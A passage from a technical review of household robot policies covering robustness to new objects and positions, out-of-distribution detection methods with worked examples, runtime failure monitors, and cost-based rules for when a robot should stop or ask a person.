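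Gu and colleagues had no incentive to make their own method, HAF-VLA, look fragile, so the losses they report for it are probably more trustworthy than its advantage over π0.5.

### New objects and new positions

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies in simulation on tasks such as putting an apple on a tray. They trained every policy on the same demonstrations and ran it 50 times on each task. One version of the test used a single robot arm and another used two. They also ran GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had received none of the demonstrations, ten times on each task in the two-arm version.

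| Kind of task | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| New positions or a different arm | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Kinds of object absent from training | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |

Each row covers a different set of tasks, so subtracting one row from another mixes the effect of the change with differences in difficulty. For example, the one-arm test of new positions contains 10 tasks, and the familiar set contains 70. π0.5's better result with objects in new positions therefore doesn't show that moving the objects helped.

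Wilcox and colleagues also compared matching tasks to test new positions and new examples of familiar objects. In the one-arm test of positions, the target objects lay on one half of the table in training and on the other half in the test. Success generally fell, with large losses for π0 and GR00T N1.6 (a later version of the policy in RoboCasa-Shift) and a comparatively small one for π0.5. New examples of familiar objects, such as a peach with a different shape and colouring, reduced success more evenly across the policies.

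π0.5 did worst on tasks with kinds of object absent from its training, and there is no matching comparison to show whether those tasks are simply harder. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol suggest they are not. It had not been trained on either set of tasks, and it did better on these than on the ones familiar to π0.5. This evidence is indirect, because the mix of tasks differs between the sets and GPT-6.1-Sol is much better at picking things up and putting them down than at opening doors and drawers. It also took about 13 times as long to compute its movements as the simulated robot took to make them.

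### Completing the wrong task

A robot that fails may do nothing useful, or it may carry out the task on the wrong object. Wilcox and colleagues measured this by putting several objects and destinations in every scene and recording when the robot completed a task that nobody had asked for. If $S$ is the rate of success at the requested task and $D$ the rate of completing a different one, their language-following rate is

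$$L=\frac{S}{S+D}.$$

On familiar one-arm tasks, $L$ was 87.6% for π0.5. It fell to 44.1% with kinds of object absent from training, so when the robot completed a task, it was more often the wrong one than the right one. Combined with the success rate of 26.4%, this gives a $D$ of about 33%, meaning that the robot competently moved the wrong object in about a third of all runs.

Many of π0.5's mistakes in the one-arm tests involved objects that look alike. It often picked up an apple when the instruction asked for a peach or a tomato. A robot that mistakes a pet for a rug and washes it fails in the same way, since its movements may be right for washing a rug. A success rate alone would not distinguish this failure from dropping the sponge and stopping.

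### LIBERO-Plus

Much of the earlier evidence on policies comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The best recent policies succeed on more than 98% of its runs, so it no longer distinguishes between strong policies. LIBERO-Plus (2025) adds controlled changes to the LIBERO tasks. RoboCasa-Shift drew on LIBERO-Plus in choosing which conditions to vary.

Wilcox and colleagues criticise LIBERO-Plus and a similar follow-up for keeping LIBERO's original training data, which they consider easy to overfit. They say that all current policies score close to zero on both follow-ups, which would make these benchmarks of little use for ranking policies. However, they were promoting a rival benchmark, and their criticism covers both follow-ups in one sentence without giving any scores, so it is not a measurement of how much policies lose on LIBERO-Plus.

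Their own experiments do show that a policy design can score well on LIBERO and poorly elsewhere. A diffusion policy without a pretrained image-and-text model succeeded 90.7% of the time after training on a set of 90 LIBERO tasks. The same design, trained on the MESA demonstrations, succeeded in 1.6% of runs on MESA's familiar one-arm tasks. They attribute this to MESA's greater variety of objects and positions, which makes it harder for a policy to connect the instruction to the right object.

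### Where the results agree and conflict

Moving things by a few centimetres can make a robot perform much worse, even though a family might not think of pushing the kitchen table closer to the wall as a change. GR00T N1.5 lost 15 points when its starting position moved by about 5 cm. Both humanoid policies did worse when the researchers moved the table or the starting position, and several policies in MESA did worse with objects in new places.

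Results differ on how well π0.5 copes with such changes. It was comparatively robust in MESA, where the target objects were moved to the other half of the table, but it lost 30 points when Gu and colleagues moved a table by 30 cm. The robot in MESA's one-arm test stays in one place, while Gu and colleagues' humanoid has to walk to the table and stop at the right distance. The training data also differed, and MESA used a new arrangement of objects for every demonstration. Either difference could explain the different results, as could chance in a test with ten runs.

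Dimmer lighting caused little loss in RoboCasa-Shift, and π0.5 on the humanoid completed only three fewer steps out of 30. Ferdous found that darkness can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, but he darkened his photographs much further and added noise. Performance may fall only slightly in moderately dim light, then drop sharply below some light level.

The results for blur conflict more sharply. Motion blur made little difference in Ferdous's test, but strong blur in RoboCasa-Shift reduced success to zero. The tests used different kinds of blur and different models, and their tasks require different information. A model can recognise a plate of noodles from its colours and general shape, but a robot needs to know where the edge of a bowl is to within about a centimetre. A manufacturer should therefore not assume that a policy will tolerate blur because a vision model can still name the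 objects.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

These results cannot be averaged into one figure for how much performance a robot loses in a new home, because they measure different things. RoboCasa-Shift and MESA count completed tasks, while HAF-VLA gives credit for partial progress. The WLA³ results contain no loss to average.

How robust a policy looks can depend on whether its loss is measured in points or as a share of its original score. The office chair lowered both humanoid policies' scores by 26.7 points, so they were equally robust by that measure. But HAF-VLA lost 40% of its original score, while π0.5 lost 50%. A policy with a low original score will usually lose fewer points because it has fewer to lose.

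The average would also depend on which changes the researchers chose. Adding another level of strong blur to RoboCasa-Shift would raise the average loss for the same robot, and adding another level of dimming would lower it. None of the tests here samples changes in proportion to how often they happen in homes. The controlled tests also mostly make one change at a time. Several changes can occur together in a real home, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

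The ranking of policies may carry over between simulation and reality even when their success rates do not. MESA's ranking of policies broadly matches their ranking on RoboArena, where people compare policies on real robots. But when Wilcox and colleagues took versions of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 trained on real robot data and ran them in their simulator without further training, the policies completed fewer than 2% of the intermediate steps.

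### Tests with animals and people

None of the changes tested in RoboCasa-Shift, HAF-VLA, WLA³ or MESA adds an animal or a moving person to the scene. Two studies from earlier sections do include animals or people. Bae and colleagues placed a simulated dog, cat or baby near a robot's route, but the robot only had to drive past. In the tests for RePO-VLA, a person deliberately disturbed the robot while it worked. Neither study compares the same household chore with and without an animal in the room.

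Researchers could run that comparison in a simulator as a paired test, once with a cat crossing the floor and once with the floor empty. They would need to record more than whether the robot finished the chore, because a robot that washed the lettuce but knocked over the cat on the way to the sink would otherwise count as a success.

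## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A robot that has never met a cat might still detect that the cat is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. A detector computes a novelty score $s(x)$ for each input and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold:

$$s(x)>\tau.$$

Developers rarely have examples of the things their robot will fail to recognise, so they usually choose the threshold using familiar images, for example by picking the value that 5% of held-out images exceed. The robot will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar inputs, if it works in homes like the training homes. The developers still have to test the robot on cats to find out how many it will flag as unfamiliar.

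### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector performs without requiring a choice of threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains it as the chance that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, here an unfamiliar input scoring higher than a familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%.

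A working robot needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Many papers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs trigger an alarm, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. They call this figure FPR95, for "false positive rate", because they count familiar inputs as the positives. "Miss rate at 5% false alarms" is a clearer name.

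The same detector can look good on one of the three figures and poor on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of cats get higher novelty scores than any familiar object, and the other 10% look so much like cushions that their scores have the same distribution as those of familiar objects. The AUROC is then $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.5=95\%$, and the miss rate at 5% false alarms is 9.5%. But to catch 95% of cats, the detector must catch half of the cushion-like ones, and a threshold low enough to do that also flags half of all familiar objects, so the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 50%.

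### Highest softmax probability

The simplest novelty score uses the classifier's confidence:

$$s(x)=1-\max_k p_k.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline for better methods to improve on. The score is 0.07 for the cat that the four-label classifier identified as a rug with 93% confidence. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on how confident the classifier usually is about real rugs. If its confidence is nearly always above 99%, then 93% is suspiciously low.

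A badly calibrated model can still be a useful detector if it is usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so confidence distinguished digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper writing.

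### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a novelty score that keeps the overall level of the classifier's scores, which softmax discards:

$$s(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is the negative log of the summed exponentials of the scores. For the cat's scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1, it is about −6.07. Subtracting 5 from every score raises the energy to about −1.07 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With a threshold of −3, only the lower set of scores would trigger an alarm.

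The two methods are closely related, because the log of the highest softmax probability is the highest score minus the log of the summed exponentials. In the example, this is $6-6.07$ for the first set and $1-1.07$ for the second. Both equal $-0.07$, because the subtraction removes the overall level of the scores.

Each training example pushes the correct label's score up and the other scores down by the same total amount. The highest score therefore tends to rise on familiar images, and the log of the sum rises with it. The usual training loss doesn't directly require familiar images to have a high level, though, since lowering every score by 5 leaves the loss unchanged.

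In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 100% confidence to a CIFAR-10 image and 99% to a photograph of a house number, but their negative energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, with the false alarm rate held at 5%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on house numbers and pictures of textures.

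Energy can also fail far from the training data. In the networks that Hein and colleagues studied, the highest class score can grow without limit as an input moves farther away. The log of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which determines the energy, then grows too, so the input looks more and more familiar.

### Distance to training examples

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes before its last layer. Developers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

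$$s(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot. For example, using invented numbers, suppose the network has two independent features, woolliness and roundness, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An object that is 2 units woollier than the average rug has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2=1$. One that is 2 units rounder has a squared distance of $(2/0.5)^2=16$, because rugs vary much less in roundness.

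The nearest-neighbour method does not summarise each class by an average. It stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest example, $x_{(k)}$:

$$s(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert.$$

Comparing an input with individual training examples suits a class with several distinct types, such as shaggy and flat woven rugs, whose average might not resemble any real rug. But the robot has to store and search many examples.

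### Disagreement among models

An ensemble of separately trained networks offers another signal. If $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ are the networks' probabilities for an image and $\bar p$ is their average, disagreement can be measured by

$$s(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when every label is equally likely. Suppose one network gives a 100% probability that a shape is a rug and another gives a 100% probability that it is a cushion. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is 50% for each label, which has an entropy of 0.69, so the novelty score is 0.69. If both networks had instead given 50% to each label, the score would be zero because their predictions match. This can happen when bad light makes a familiar object ambiguous.

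Disagreement between networks may shrink as developers collect more data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this using many plausible versions of the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the versions became more alike and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. A robot maker that records more rugs could therefore make its networks agree more strongly that a cat is a rug.

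However, all the versions in that test used the same features. Separately trained networks may differ more, as 50 networks did on ObjectNet in a study by D'Amour and colleagues.

### Obvious and close novelties

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the miss rate at 5% false alarms for three of the networks, using the best detector in each case. A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would miss 95%.

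| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The stronger networks detect nearly all the plants, but even they miss about two thirds of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because a developer has to choose a detector before knowing what kinds of unfamiliar input will appear.

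Some of the misses on older collections are not real mistakes, because the missed pictures do contain ImageNet objects. When other researchers removed such pictures from samples of 11 collections, EVA02-L's average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On Textures, it fell from 21.2% to 9.7%.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard because its images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where the original labellers had given them a wrong label. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators examine 2,597 doubtful images and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. Because people had already mislabelled these images, the miss rate on them is a poor estimate of how often a detector would miss an average unfamiliar object.

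The choice of novelty score made less difference on these images than the choice of network, with some exceptions.

| Novelty score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to equal length | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |

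Energy scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than softmax scores on two of these networks, but worse on ResNet-50. With DINOv3, scaling the features to equal length cut the Mahalanobis miss rate by 18 points, so a small technical choice can matter more than the choice between detector families. Each of the 21 detectors uses a single network, so the comparison does not cover methods that measure disagreement among models.

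A detector may miss novelties that look obvious to a person. *AOE* (2026) reports that the softmax baseline, used on a network trained on CIFAR-100, missed 54.8% of the novelties that researchers class as close to the training data and 58.7% of those they class as far from it.

### Listing what the robot does not know

A detector built on an image-and-text model such as CLIP can use words for unfamiliar things. Developers give it the robot's known labels and a second list of negative labels, such as "cat", "dog" and "ferret". Let $a(x,t)$ be a positive number that grows with the similarity between image $x$ and label $t$. The novelty score is the negative labels' share of the total:

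$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{negative}}a(x,t)}{\sum_{t\in\text{known}}a(x,t)+\sum_{t\in\text{negative}}a(x,t)}.$$

The results depend heavily on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried three lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k with eight image-and-text models. The average miss rate was 74.6% with 5,000 words from a general dictionary database, 58.6% with 20 similar-looking things suggested by GPT-5.4 for each known class, and 13.8% with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

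A developer who doesn't know what the robot will meet wouldn't have that last list, but it shows that the models' features already contain most of the necessary information. The best list also depends on the kind of new input. On the iNaturalist plants, the miss rate was 1.2% with the dictionary words and 40.4% with GPT-5.4's suggestions.

Other recent detectors of this kind also miss close novelties more often than obvious ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports miss rates of 18.2% on Textures and 60.9% on NINCO. *TINS* (2026) reports a miss rate of 0.2% on iNaturalist. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its miss rate was 2.9% for obvious novelties and 33.4% for close ones, compared with 20.0% and 62.5% for an earlier method.

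A robot maker can list many of the pets a robot might encounter in advance, since people keep fairly few kinds of animals at home. A detector that uses this list works partly by recognising the listed animals, such as cats, so it offers less protection against something nobody thought to list.

### When unfamiliar objects are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar objects with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 99,900 familiar objects, or 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

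$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%.$$

A robot that examines 1,000 objects a day would raise about 50 false alarms and about one correct one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% without the robot missing more unfamiliar objects.

Looking at the same object again may not help much. If a rug's unusual pattern triggers an alarm, it will probably do so in the next hundred frames as well.

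AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it is the same whether unfamiliar objects are common or rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes this measure as particularly informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

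A detector's precision on a benchmark depends on what share of the images are unfamiliar. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the baseline detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 97%, but about two thirds of the test images were unfamiliar. The same detector would score far lower in a home where 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar.

### Can a detector learn from familiar examples alone?

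A detector that trains only on familiar examples has to infer where familiar things end. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when this is possible. In their set-up, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and returns a rule that labels familiar inputs and flags the rest. The rule's risk $R_D$ is its average loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if

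$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_h R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n)$$

for every mixture that might occur, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The second term is the lowest risk that any available rule could reach.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably without restrictions on how familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed. Overlap between the two kinds of input is one obstacle, but under some conditions detection is impossible even without it.

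A household example suggests why a detector can fail. Suppose none of the training homes contained a grey, woolly, rounded object. In one customer's home such an object is a rare kind of cushion, and in another it is a cat. The detector has the same training data in both homes, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Collecting data from more homes would reveal some of the rare cushions, but many other rare kinds could always remain.

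Fang and colleagues also show that detection of unfamiliar images can be learned when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the number of examples needed vary from case to case, without a limit fixed in advance. Detection is then learnable if every familiar input is more than some known distance $\delta$ from every unfamiliar one.

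A simple detector raises an alarm whenever an input is more than $\delta$ from every training example. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. This is essentially the nearest-neighbour method with $k=1$.

The disagreement is therefore about whether such a gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks may have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible for plants and ImageNet objects, but less so for a curled-up cat and a cushion. Because the training data contain no cats, they cannot show whether a gap separates the two.

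### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues raise another objection, that softmax, energy and distance methods don't directly measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax and energy depend on the scores a classifier gives its known labels, and distance methods depend on the features it learned for telling those labels apart.

The earlier example with woolliness and roundness shows how this method can both flag familiar objects and miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose the average rug has a woolliness of 7 and a roundness of 1, and the average cushion has a woolliness of 6 and a roundness of 7. If the features follow bell curves, about 5% of familiar objects have a squared distance from their category's average above 6, so developers set the threshold at 6.

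A family buys a rug of plaited straw, with a woolliness of 1 and a roundness of 1. Its squared distance from the average rug is $(6/2)^2=9$, so it triggers an alarm, even though the classifier may label it correctly and the robot could clean it as usual. Then the cat curls up on the floor, with a woolliness of 8 and a roundness of 7.5. Its squared distance from the average cushion is

$$\left(\frac{2}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.5}{0.5}\right)^2=2,$$

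so there is no alarm. The network has no feature for whiskers or breathing, and no threshold can recover information that its features leave out.

Li and colleagues produced a real case of this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks trained on more varied data have richer features, which reduces the problem. Li and colleagues measured how much of the problem remains by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. Ordinary detectors did worse, and much of their shortfall came from features irrelevant to the particular novelty. Choosing the best features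 for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

This fits the results with negative labels. In both cases, a detector improves greatly once someone specifies the kind of novelty to expect. The claim that these methods answer "the wrong questions" therefore seems too strong for novelties that developers can anticipate, though it is more convincing for others.

Adding a fifth label, "something else", has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It put bottles and cans in that class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A robot that learned "something else" from bottles and cans might likewise fail to put a cat in that class.

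Developers can also train a classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. Liu and colleagues used such images to train for a difference in energy, which reduced the average miss rate on their six collections from 33% to 3%. But when Li and colleagues trained a network for low confidence on such images, its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar things fell by more than 10%. A robot trained this way might flag more cats as unfamiliar but recognise fewer rugs in dim light.

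Predicting whether a robot is about to make a mistake is often more useful than detecting that an input is unfamiliar. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish a shift in the data from a model's "domain of competence", the conditions in which its predictions can be trusted. A model can be wrong about a rare object even if the data has not shifted, and it can be right about a new one. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the task. Confusing a stool with a box is safe if the robot only has to drive around it, but not if the robot has to put a vase on the stool. Sinha and colleagues add that it is often unclear how results on image benchmarks carry over to a complete robot.

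Some failures involve no unfamiliar object. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of the platform-game agent that ran past the moved coin. Plaut's team let the agent ask for help when a detector flagged an input. Detectors based on an ensemble or on an input's distance from the centre of the training data did no better than asking at random. A score based on the highest action probability did better, though no method had more than moderate success.

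Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those in image benchmarks. A household robot would face a similar difficulty if a cat fell asleep under a blanket the robot had washed many times, because the only visible change would be a lump in the blanket.

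## Noticing a failing task and choosing a safe response

A runtime monitor is software that checks for signs that a task is going wrong. It works like a novelty detector, but computes its score from everything the robot has observed and done so far in the task. For example, a cat asleep under a blanket may not look unusual in any single picture, but the chore will soon start to go wrong as the blanket moves, the sponge misses it, and the robot falls behind its usual pace.

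The robot then has to choose a better response than carrying on. It could look again from another angle, slow down, stop, ask a person, or switch to a simpler, more cautious behaviour, called a fallback.

### Inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel that checks for two kinds of failure. One is erratic movement. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. A robot going round a chair might plan to pass on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, and hit the chair.

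A policy with a random element can produce different plans even when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. If $P_i$ and $P_{i+1}$ are the distributions of two successive plans over the steps they share, and $D$ is a distance between distributions, the failure score after $j$ rounds of replanning is

$$\eta_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}D(P_i,P_{i+1}).$$

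Adding up the distances lets the monitor catch a robot that jitters slightly throughout the task. The threshold is the level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

A robot can also fail while moving smoothly, for example by washing the wrong object. To detect this, Sentinel sends the camera video, a description of the task and the time limit to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a robot that is only failing to make progress seldom needs urgent attention, but a robot that is harming a pet, however smoothly it moves, would.

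In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel's consistency check caught eight failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm among the ten successes. In simulated tests where the robot moved smoothly during most failures, the consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures, and the combination caught 93%.

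Watching the task also avoids a weakness of novelty detection, which can flag unfamiliar conditions even when the robot is succeeding. In one simulated test, researchers changed the size and shape of a box that two robots had to close, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with familiar ones flagged all the successful runs. One version of the consistency check flagged only 7% of them and still caught 99% of the failures.

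Agia and colleagues point out that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them, so the robot may already have done something harmful, such as wiping a cat with a sponge. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, by predicting the camera features that would result.

### Signals inside the policy

Other monitors use the numbers that a policy computes internally or receives as input. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor trained only on successful runs because robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Its best version learns which combinations of camera features and joint positions are common in successful runs and gives uncommon ones a high score. The threshold for flagging a failure changes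 during the task, since a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a towel may be abnormal while it folds one.

*SAFE* (2025) also uses failed runs. It reports that when a VLA fails, its internal features tend to move into the same region, even when the tasks differ. *SAFE* trains a small network to turn these features into a failure score. In simulation, one version had an average AUROC of 81% on the tasks it was trained on and 78% on new ones. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's computations.

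Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, used a simpler signal. They fitted a linear formula that estimates from the VLA's features how much of the task remains. The training data need no human labels, because in a successful run of length $T$ the share remaining at time $t$ is $1-t/T$. The monitor compares the estimate with the share that would remain in a run of average length. Suppose a chore usually takes 40 seconds, so half of it should remain after 20 seconds. If the formula estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind.

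The table shows how well several monitors detected failures in 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of which failed. The thresholds were set so that 5% of successful runs triggered false alarms. Robometer is a separate vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | By three quarters | By the end | Average point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
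| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, without memory | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 8% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, with extra training | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

Even the quickest monitor had missed nearly two thirds of the failures by the halfway point, and every monitor missed at least 23% altogether.

Sentinel's consistency check did no better than guessing in these tests, with an AUROC of 48%. It was designed for a different kind of policy, which may explain part of the difference. FAIL-Detect's score fell from 90% on familiar tasks to 63% on new ones, so distributional shift affected the monitor too. The progress probe's score stayed at about 90%.

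On a real robot arm, the progress probe did better on average than the other monitors, but its results for individual tasks were unstable. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well it distinguished good moments from bad ones while the robot poured coffee beans, its AUROC was 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A version trained without that task scored 84% on it. Each task had only 20 runs, and a few spilled beans take up very little of the image.

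No single signal detects every failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two, one of which is better at detecting when a policy is stuck repeating the same action, so it might catch a robot that keeps grabbing at an escaping cat.

### Whether acting on an alarm helps

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured what a robot gains by responding to an alarm. They saved simulated runs at regular intervals, then tried different responses from each saved point. One was to let the policy continue. Another was a fixed recovery script that froze the arm, in some cases had it lower and release what it held, pulled it back, and returned control to the policy.

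A moment counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. Of 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, only 14 contained a moment that was recoverable by continuing, while 33 contained one that was recoverable with the script. For π0.5, the number was 25 of 55 either way. For a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number from 50 to 43 of 51. A pause that looks cautious can therefore make a policy more likely to fail.

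The researchers also worked out when it pays to stop and start the task again. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $S$ the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and $F$ the average cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded. A false-alarm rate $f$ is worthwhile if

$$f<\frac{p\,d\,S}{(1-p)\,F}.$$

They assigned a penalty of 1 to each restart and 0.1 to a typical successful run. For OpenVLA-OFT and a monitor that counts the time since the arm last moved noticeably, $p$ was 13.7%, $d$ was 87.9%, $S$ was 0.09 and $F$ was 1.24, which limits $f$ to about 1%. They had chosen the threshold to give 5% false alarms, but on new data it gave 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have led to a lower total penalty. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if it gave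 false alarms in at most 2.0–3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

These figures count only time and restarts. Every failure in the study was a run that reached its time limit without doing any damage. If each failure also did damage as bad as one restart, and alarms always came in time to prevent it, $S$ would rise to 1.09 and $F$ to 1.40. The break-even false-alarm rate would then be about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. A household worried that the robot might hurt its cat should accept far more false alarms than one that only wants the dishes done.

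The time limit also made the monitors look better than they were. All failed runs lasted until the limit, so run length alone could separate them perfectly from successes. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked only at the early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor that waits for movement fell from 98% to 64%.

### When a question is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a robot should ask a person. Suppose that washing an animal costs 1,000 and asking costs 1, in whatever unit measures the owner's annoyance. If the chance that a shape is an animal is $p$, washing it has an expected cost of $1{,}000p$. Asking is cheaper when

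$$1{,}000\,p>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.1\%.$$

If a robot is 99% sure that an object is a rug, but there is a 1% chance that it is an animal, the robot should still ask a person.

Looking again can carry a smaller penalty than asking a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking from another side carries a penalty of 0.1 and lets the robot recognise 90% of animals without ever mistaking a rug for one. If the robot recognises an animal, it leaves it alone, with no further penalty. Otherwise, it washes or asks, whichever has the lower expected penalty.

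| Chance of an animal | Wash now | Look again, then decide | Ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.65 | 1 |

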